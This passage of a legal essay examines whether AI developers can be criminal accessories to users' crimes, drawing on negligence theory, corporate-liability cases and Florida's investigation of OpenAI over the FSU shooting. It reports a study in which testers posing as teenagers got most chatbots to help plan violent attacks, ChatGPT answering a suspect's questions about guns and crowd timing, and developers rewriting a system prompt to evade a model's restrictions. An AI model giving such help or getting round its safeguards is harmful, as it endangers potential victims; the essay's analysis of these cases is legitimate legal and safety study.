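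Even for downloadable models, treating a developer's certainty that some users will commit crimes as intention would have strange results. In *Against the Odds*, Helmreich and Pritchard (2021) describe a drug company that sells a painkiller knowing that a tiny but predictable share of patients will die from it. They think selling it may be permissible. Few people would say the company intends those deaths. A court could try to avoid finding that it intended them by considering whether it had a good enough reason to sell the drug, but that reason would then matter much more than the company's certainty.

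Kenneth Simons, cited by Helmreich and Pritchard, found it surprisingly hard to distinguish ethically between large organisations that expect to harm someone and individuals who knowingly harm a particular person. He thought the law might still be right to treat them differently, which seems sensible for complicity too. The company in version 1 may bear considerable blame, but it did not intend to assist the attack on this firm.

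### Telling careful companies from careless ones

Helmreich and Pritchard wrote about negligence, not complicity, but their examples show that a company's reasons for taking a risk can matter as well as how certain the harm is. They imagine a bus company, Breakout, whose brakes fail in very rare weather. Better brakes would cost nearly half its profits. The risk on any one journey is low enough to pass the usual legal test, which compares the cost of precautions with the likelihood and severity of the harm. But Breakout also owns a car service. It has worked out that occasional bus crashes drive customers to the cars, and it keeps the buses running partly because it hopes for crashes.

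A second company, Flakeout, runs the same buses with the same brakes. Its researchers think they may have found a free way to replace the brakes, but the board can't be bothered to listen. A crash is equally likely at both companies, and would be just as likely at a third company that was trying hard to find a solution.

One reply is that due care just means striking the right balance between costs and harms, whatever a company hopes for. Helmreich and Pritchard answer with the example of a train driver who calculates that a ten-minute nap on the emptiest stretch of track will make him safer overall. Even if he is right, they think he has been negligent towards anyone he hits while asleep, because he was not trying to avoid that person.

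They propose that a careful person either reasonably expects to harm nobody or is taking steps to remove whatever makes that expectation unreasonable. They call this the "effortful stance". They would also judge a risk by how easily the harm could come about, not purely by its probability.

This test fits AI developers quite well. If one plainly worded request produces working ransomware, a user could very easily commit a crime. Committing one is harder if the user has to split the request into dozens of harmless-looking pieces, although among 200 million users somebody is bound to have the patience. A court could also consider whether the company fixed the weaknesses its testers reported.

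The weakness of the proposal is that a company could spend heavily on filters that barely work and then cite that spending to the jury as evidence of effort. Five extortions are also much better than 100, whatever the company's attitude, and a test should give some weight to that difference. Effort and results both seem relevant to whether a company was careful, but neither shows that it meant to help a criminal.

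### What developers already know

Large developers know a good deal about how criminals use their systems, and some publish what they find. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. It banned the accounts. After a report like that, a developer can hardly claim it had not considered that its systems might be used for extortion.

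Outsiders also test these systems. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* notes that the scenarios were meant to reflect real attacks in the United States and the European Union. The researchers first signalled an interest in violence, then asked about targets and weapons.

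About three quarters of the responses gave some help, and 12 per cent discouraged the user. Engadget reported that Perplexity helped in every test and Meta AI in 97 per cent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude tried to talk the user out of violence in 76 per cent of its responses. According to the group's summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, Character.AI encouraged violence.

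Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The researchers were pretending to be attackers, so the results cannot show how often real users ask for such help or whether getting it makes an attack more likely. A chatbot could also rank well by refusing anything that mentions weapons, including a novelist's questions. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed.

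The comparison is still useful. All ten companies could foresee that a few of their users would be violent, so a rule based on foresight alone would treat them alike, but the test found large differences in how their chatbots responded. Kaun (2026), presenting the results for the group, argued that Claude's performance proves that effective safeguards are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them. The claim about technical possibility is reasonable, but it is harder for outsiders to establish that companies chose this, since a weak safeguard may result from a choice, a mistake or a hurried release.

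### From a crowd to a suspect

A company that monitors its users can identify some of the criminals, which moves it from version 1 towards version 2. But this may happen gradually, because an automatic warning is very weak evidence against a user when nearly all users are innocent.

In the earlier example of 200 million users with 100 extortionists among them, the company might have a very good detector that flags 99 per cent of the extortionists and only one innocent user in 10,000. These figures are also invented. The detector would flag 99 extortionists and about 20,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 200 would be guilty. The company would have a reason to look more closely at the flagged accounts, but it would not yet know that any particular one belonged to a criminal. If an employee then read an account's requests and found a draft ransom demand, the company would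 very nearly know that this user was a criminal.

According to Kaun, OpenAI's staff, in one such review, flagged a ChatGPT user for activity they linked to potential violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. Months later, the same person allegedly killed eight people and injured 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

OpenAI banned the account and so ended whatever help it was giving through it, which the company in version 2 failed to do. The complaint against OpenAI, that it warned nobody, is serious, but complicity law is badly suited to it because failing to report a person to the police does not ordinarily assist his crime. The numbers partly excuse a company for not reporting everyone its software flags, but that excuse is much weaker once its staff have examined a particular account and found it alarming enough to close.

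### The risk of finding out

Before a company tests its assistant, its managers may know only that some users will do something illegal. After testing, they know what type of crime to expect, which is the sort of knowledge *Bainbridge* requires.

If foresight alone were enough for guilt, a company whose tests helped it cut the expected number of extortions from 100 to five would be guilty of all five, while a company that ran no tests and allowed 100 might be guilty of none, unless it had been wilfully blind.

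Few juries would believe that a company with 200 million users had never thought of something as familiar as ransomware, and reports by other developers and campaign groups make ignorance harder to claim every year. A foresight standard is therefore likely to discourage companies most from testing for unfamiliar kinds of misuse, which they may discover only by looking for them. These are also the tests the public would most like them to run.

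A company worried about prosecution might keep testing but write vaguer reports, share them only with its lawyers, or stop publishing what it learned about criminals. Each of these would make other developers slower to spot the same problem. The size of this effect is uncertain. Companies also test because regulators and customers expect it, and because a product that helps criminals is bad for business.

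An objective standard of foreseeability would not reward ignorance in this way, but testing could still add to a developer's legal risk. A developer that looked harder than its competitors might find a danger that nobody else had considered, and a claimant could then use its report to argue that the danger was foreseeable.

Under the intention rule, a company that found a weakness and fixed it can show the jury its record of the repair, which is good evidence against inferring intention from the test report. A company that did nothing is at greater risk of conviction, although the jury would still have to decide whether it meant to help anyone commit a crime. Parliament could reduce the remaining risk with a defence of having taken all reasonable steps, like the one for nudification tools.

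## What investigations and prosecutions of companies show

A company has no mind of its own, so a court must look at particular people to decide what it intended. At a large developer, the staff who find a danger may never meet those who decide to release the product. Their emails may prove what each person knew without showing that anyone wanted to help a criminal. If intention is nearly impossible to prove against a company, the intention rule may protect guilty companies as well as innocent ones. Past cases give some idea of how serious this problem is, though hardly any involved AI.

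### Whose mind counts

The traditional English rule attributes to a company only the fault of the people who form its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), Tesco advertised a discount on washing powder but charged a customer the full price because the branch manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager's fault was not Tesco's. Roughly, only the board and those to whom it had fully delegated its powers could act as the company.

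This rule benefits large companies because their boards delegate most decisions but seldom give up control of them. In 2018 the courts dismissed fraud charges against Barclays over money it had raised from Qatar during the financial crisis. Even the chief executive and finance director did not count as the bank's directing mind for those deals, because the board had kept final authority over them.

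Parliament widened the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how those activities are managed. The head of safety at an AI company would probably qualify, but a support worker would not. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this test to offences in general.

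Under American federal law, the acts of far more people can make a company guilty. In a 1909 case about a railroad that had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers, the US Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty because of what its employees do. The employee in that case was an assistant traffic manager. According to Just Security, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

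These differences partly cancel out the differences in complicity law. Suppose that in version 2 of the coding assistant example, only a support worker knows about the extortionist. An English court might accept that knowingly serving him shows an intention to help, but it could not easily attribute the support worker's intention to the company. An American court could attribute it, but would usually require proof that the support worker wanted the extortion to succeed. The company might well escape conviction in both countries.

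### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee of a company knows enough to be guilty, but several employees together do. One might notice that a customer is asking for code that locks files, while another receives a complaint from a firm whose files that customer has locked. If they never share this information, neither knows that the customer is an extortionist.

English courts have refused to combine the faults of several people at a company to make the company guilty of an offence. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, relatives of the dead argued that the ferry company could be guilty of manslaughter on this basis. Lord Justice Bingham rejected the argument. The senior manager test does not change this, because one manager must still have committed the whole offence.

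An American appeals court was more willing to combine employees' knowledge in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. The appeals court approved this, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

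The argument is fairly persuasive for a bank with a legal duty to report, but weaker for complicity, which depends on what someone intended. Combining what two employees know does not show that either of them intended to help commit a crime. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to use combined knowledge to prove a company's guilty state of mind, even in a civil fraud case.

A developer could exploit this by separating its safety team from the staff who manage customer accounts. If senior managers did so because they strongly suspected particular customers of misuse and did not want confirmation, a court could find wilful blindness. But companies also separate teams for good reasons, such as protecting users' privacy, and outsiders would find it hard to tell why a particular company had done so.

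### FedEx and Backpage

The prosecution of FedEx failed despite a long record of warnings. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged the company with distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so. It had carried parcels for online pharmacies that sold drugs to customers who had only filled in a questionnaire. According to Just Security, prosecutors alleged that drug and food regulators and members of Congress had told FedEx more than once that this was illegal, and that it kept shipping even after learning that pharmacy owners had been arrested and convicted. UPS, a rival, had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

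FedEx went to trial before a judge in San Francisco in 2016, and the prosecutors dropped the case four days later without explanation. Before the trial, the judge had doubted that they could prove FedEx knew about the illegal drugs and meant to help distribute them. He had also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly but never told it to stop serving online pharmacies.

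Backpage, a classified advertising website, made much of its money from prostitution. In 2018 prosecutors charged seven people who had created or run it, mainly with facilitating prostitution and laundering the proceeds. The facilitation charge required proof of a specific intent to promote or facilitate the crime, which is close to what American law requires of an accessory.

Prosecutors had plenty of evidence against Backpage. Its staff edited advertisements to remove explicit offers of sex for money and then published them. They also taught advertisers how to reword notices that broke the site's rules. After a competitor closed its adult section, Backpage tried to win that business by using contractors abroad to create and promote advertisements. It also capped the number of reports it sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children.

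Backpage's chief executive and sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the others. The company also pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. In 2023 a jury convicted three more executives, but one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of a money laundering offence. It acquitted two managers who had supervised the site's moderators. The jury seems to have considered each defendant's part separately, despite the strong evidence about the business as a whole.

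Just Security identifies three differences between the Backpage and FedEx cases. Backpage gave criminals detailed help, some of its advice was useful only to them, and it built its business around them. FedEx gave the pharmacies much the same delivery service as its other customers, and they accounted for a small share of its business.

This comparison is useful but slightly oversimplified, because the indictment alleged that FedEx had treated the pharmacies differently in some ways. According to the indictment, FedEx had adopted a special credit policy for them because they often shut down suddenly, and had held some parcels for collection after drivers complained of threats from drug buyers. No court decided whether this showed an intention to help. The case is also weak authority for the view that knowledge alone is never enough, because the prosecutors never explained why they dropped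 the charges.

### Tornado Cash and Alien Chat

Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, software that mixes different people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. Its users included North Korean hackers. In 2023 prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The defence argued that he had published a privacy tool and could not stop criminals from using it, because nobody could alter the central part of the software.

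Prosecutors alleged that Storm and his partners publicly announced a screen to keep out sanctioned users while agreeing in private messages that it would not work. At Backpage, too, apparent moderation helped advertisers get past the rules. A filter is good evidence against an intention to help criminals only if the people who installed it thought it would stop some of them. The company in version 1 has such evidence, because its testers found that its filters block most of the attempts they could devise.

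In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of the money transmission charge, which by then concerned moving money that he knew came from crime. The jury could not agree on the other two charges, so prosecutors were free to try him again on those. Proving that he knew where the money came from was presumably easier than proving that he had joined a plan to launder it. About two weeks after the verdict, the Justice Department gave its assurance that it would bring no new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software.

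Alien Chat was a Chinese app where users talked with AI companions, often about sex. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court sentenced one of its developers to four years in prison and another to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit. The court relied on evidence that they had rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's messages, to get around the underlying model's restrictions. The developers said they had wanted to make the characters more lifelike. They appealed, and a higher court in Shanghai began hearing the case in January 2026.

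The court treated the developers as having produced the obscene material themselves, so this was not a complicity case. It still shows the kind of evidence an AI developer can leave behind. Instructions telling a model to ignore its restrictions are a written record of what somebody wanted it to do, so they are better evidence of intention than a test report showing that users can get around those restrictions.

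| Case | Charges | Main evidence of intention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx | Distributing controlled drugs; conspiracy | Kept shipping after official warnings | Prosecutors dropped the case during the trial |
| Backpage executives | Facilitating prostitution; money laundering | Edited advertisements and coached advertisers | Two pleaded guilty; jury convicted three and acquitted two |
| Roman Storm (Tornado Cash) | Conspiracies involving money laundering, sanctions and money transmission | Private messages about a screen that would not work | Convicted on one charge; jury deadlocked on two |
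| Alien Chat developers | Producing obscene material for profit | Instructions to get around a model's restrictions | Convicted and sentenced to prison; both appealed |

The cases suggest that prosecutors can prove intention when people at a business adapt it to suit criminals, because adapting it leaves records. They have more trouble when a business gives criminals an ordinary service and does not much care, as the company in version 2 does. But four cases from two countries, involving different crimes, are too few to establish a general rule, and prosecutors presumably never charged most of the companies whose records showed nothing useful.

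### When prosecutors did not need intention

If intention were the main obstacle, companies should do worse under a lower standard. Two American cases suggest that they may not.

In the late 1970s Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto caught fire in a collision, killing three people. The prosecution argued that Ford's executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and chose to save money. It did not have to prove that they wanted anyone to die. The jury acquitted Ford, and Just Security takes the verdict as a sign of how hard such cases are. But the judge had excluded many of Ford's internal documents, and a jury that saw them might have decided differently.

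In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television programme.

A Californian case that did not involve a company shows what a successful prosecution may require. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People had warned her repeatedly that the dogs were dangerous, and in about thirty incidents they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. She still took them out unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbour. The California Supreme Court held that a person can have the mental state for murder if she knows that her conduct endangers somebody's life and carries on regardless.

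Just Security suggests that an AI developer could face a similar charge if it ignored repeated, credible warnings of a specific and imminent danger and refused to adopt feasible safeguards. That seems plausible, but a chatbot's user, unlike Knoller's dogs, freely chooses to commit a crime. Lowering the mental-state requirement would not remove that difficulty.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

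In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 21-year-old student, with murder and attempted murder. A year later they began investigating whether OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was also criminally responsible. No other criminal investigation has so directly raised the question of whether an AI developer can be an accessory to a user's violence.

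Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a general inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026. Twelve days later he said the state's Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation after its prosecutors read the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) noted that Uthmeier was running for election that November. A case like this might appeal to voters whether or not it could succeed in court.

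Uthmeier's legal theory relies on Florida's statute on principals. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), under this statute anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that somebody commits or attempts may be a principal to that crime, and is as responsible as the person who carried it out. Florida therefore calls accessories "principals" too, but the effect is much the same as in English law.

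The announcement does not mention the mental element. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, the defendant must have consciously intended that the crime take place, and must have said or done something meant to assist or encourage it. This is at least as demanding as the rule in *Jogee*, which does not require the accessory to want the crime to happen.

### What the chat logs contain

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said the man accused of the FSU shooting had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in the murder case.

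A local television station obtained thousands of the conversations, covering about a year, through a public records request. WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that the suspect asked about exercise, video games, Christianity, loneliness and suicide. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a counsellor or a crisis line. In March 2025 he asked about terrorism and past school shootings. In April he asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university, how many victims it would take to attract media coverage, how certain guns worked, and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT gave detailed answers.

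Many of these questions would be innocent alone, but together they are frightening, especially since he asked some of them in the hours and minutes before the attack (WLRN, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, 2026). But the published excerpts do not include a plain statement that he was going to shoot anyone, which matters because a person who helps without realising what the help is for is not an accomplice.

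OpenAI's spokeswoman called the shooting a tragedy but said ChatGPT was not responsible. She said it had given factual answers, using information widely available in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. She called the chatbot a general-purpose tool with hundreds of millions of daily users, and said OpenAI had contacted the police about the account after the shooting.

An accessory's help need not make any difference to the outcome, at least in English law, which weakens her point about public sources. It is also not enough that ChatGPT did not encourage the attack, since assistance counts too. The company's better argument is that it offers everyone the same tool for lawful purposes, which makes it hard to show that anybody there intended to help with a murder.

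### If ChatGPT were a person

Uthmeier said, "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The comparison effectively conveys why the chat logs are disturbing, but it leaves out the mental element of the offence, which would be the hardest to prove.

If the accused man had put the same questions to a librarian on the day of the shooting, her guilt would depend on what she thought he was doing. She might well be an accomplice if she realised that he was about to attack people and still told him what time the building was busiest. If she thought he was writing an essay about news coverage of shootings, she would be innocent, even though her answers were the same. The chat logs contain only the answers, so they cannot establish whether a person who gave them would be guilty.

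*Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) is more sympathetic to Uthmeier's comparison. Sheppard, a defence lawyer who has represented a mass shooter, thinks a human who gave these answers would be an accomplice because the gunman had made his intentions clear. But she argues software cannot want a crime to succeed, so a prosecutor must look for guilt among the people behind it.

Treating ChatGPT as an employee could avoid this only if a chatbot can have a guilty mind. American companies answer for their employees' crimes because criminal law attributes the employee's guilt to the company. Just Security expects companies to face similar claims over AI agents that act for them, and cites a 2024 civil case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. But the tribunal based its decision on the airline's responsibility for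 everything on its website, not on a rule about employees.

Sheppard suggests changing the law to allow prosecution when a chatbot has the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind, meaning that it has full information about a highly foreseeable crime and still produces answers that clearly help with it. She admits that this leaves open whom to punish. The change would also be harsher than the foresight rule, because it would make a company guilty of murder for what its product said even if everyone there had tried to prevent it.

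### Looking for a person who intended it

At his April press conference, Uthmeier said his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". He said people must be held accountable if they knew that this kind of event "might take place" and carried on for profit. Knowing that something might happen is foresight of a possibility, and failing to do what one should have done is closer to negligence, but neither is an intention to assist.

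Those remarks better fit a charge of manslaughter, which in Florida covers deaths caused by culpable negligence, meaning roughly a reckless disregard for human life. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to help the gunman, but would have to prove that OpenAI's conduct was far worse than ordinary carelessness and that it caused the deaths even though the gunman made the decision to shoot.

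By September Uthmeier was asking more directly about intention. WLRN quotes him asking what "intentionality" there was, how aware executives were of the crimes and how involved they were. He had always acknowledged that the investigation had no clear precedent and that he was not sure OpenAI was criminally liable.

The subpoenas called for OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, on cooperating with the police, and on reporting crimes. They also called for a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, the company's public statements about the attack, and its organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting.

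These documents could help prosecutors find out who was responsible for safety and whether OpenAI followed its own rules. On their own, they are more likely to prove foresight than intention. A policy for dealing with violent users shows that the company expected to have some, as any company with hundreds of millions of users would. To prove an intention to assist, Florida would probably need messages showing that somebody knew what this man was planning and chose to let ChatGPT keep helping him. The state does not seem to have alleged publicly that anyone at OpenAI read his conversations before the shooting.

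Sheppard compares developers to the defendant in *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case about a man who ran a telephone answering service. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, and tolerated them as long as they paid. The court held that he was not criminally liable unless he intended to further their crimes. A special stake in those crimes, such as higher fees, might have shown that intent. But the court also said that a jury can sometimes infer a supplier's intent from the seriousness of the crime he knows about. Few crimes are more serious than a mass shooting, so *Lauria* would not necessarily protect a developer such as OpenAI if its staff knew that one was coming.

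The investigation was still open in September 2026, when The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that it had expanded to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours would hear a gunshot. Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its staff by early December. The accused gunman's trial has been delayed again, from October 2026 to June 2027, according to Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*. Prosecutors can normally charge an accessory before the principal is convicted, but they would have to prove the principal's crime.

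### The Florida case under each rule

The original foresight rule would not make OpenAI guilty of murder, because the company and the gunman had not set out to commit any crime together. If a court dropped that requirement, OpenAI would probably be guilty, since it must have realised that some user might use ChatGPT to plan a shooting. Almost any large chatbot company with a similar user would probably be guilty too.

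If a court instead required proof of an unreasonable risk, the result would depend on what OpenAI could have done. A human reviewer might have had only minutes to notice the last questions and alert the police. But ChatGPT itself could have refused to answer, and the earlier questions about school shootings might have justified more caution. A jury would need evidence beyond the chat logs to determine how often innocent users ask similar questions and whether OpenAI had rejected a safeguard that would probably have worked.

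The evidence now public falls well short of what the intention rule requires. If an employee turned out to have understood the plan and knowingly let the account continue, an English court could find an intention to assist even if the employee was horrified by it. A Florida jury would have to find that the employee wanted the shooting to happen, or at least consciously intended it. English courts have also traditionally refused to convict companies of murder, because a company cannot serve the mandatory life sentence, so the employee would probably be the only possible defendant in England.

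The existing English offences for suppliers would not help prosecutors much either. Section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 requires the supplier to believe that the crime will happen, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have believed that this user would commit the crime. An offence modelled on the one for nudification tools would not apply, because no reasonable person would think OpenAI supplied ChatGPT for planning shootings. Florida's civil suit, by contrast, can proceed without proof that anyone intended to help a criminal.

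Uthmeier has proposed a new criminal offence for companies, which may mean he doubts that existing law is enough. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, it would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, including those with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, outside monitoring and a suspension of business in the state. Florida's legislature is not due to consider the proposal before March 2027.

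The most important detail of the proposal is what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, and The Capitolist noted that Uthmeier's office had not yet specified it. If they had to prove none, a company could be guilty because of one conversation among billions, however good its safeguards were. If they had to prove that the company meant to help the criminal, the offence would add little to the law on accessories, and the Florida State University case would probably fail under it too.
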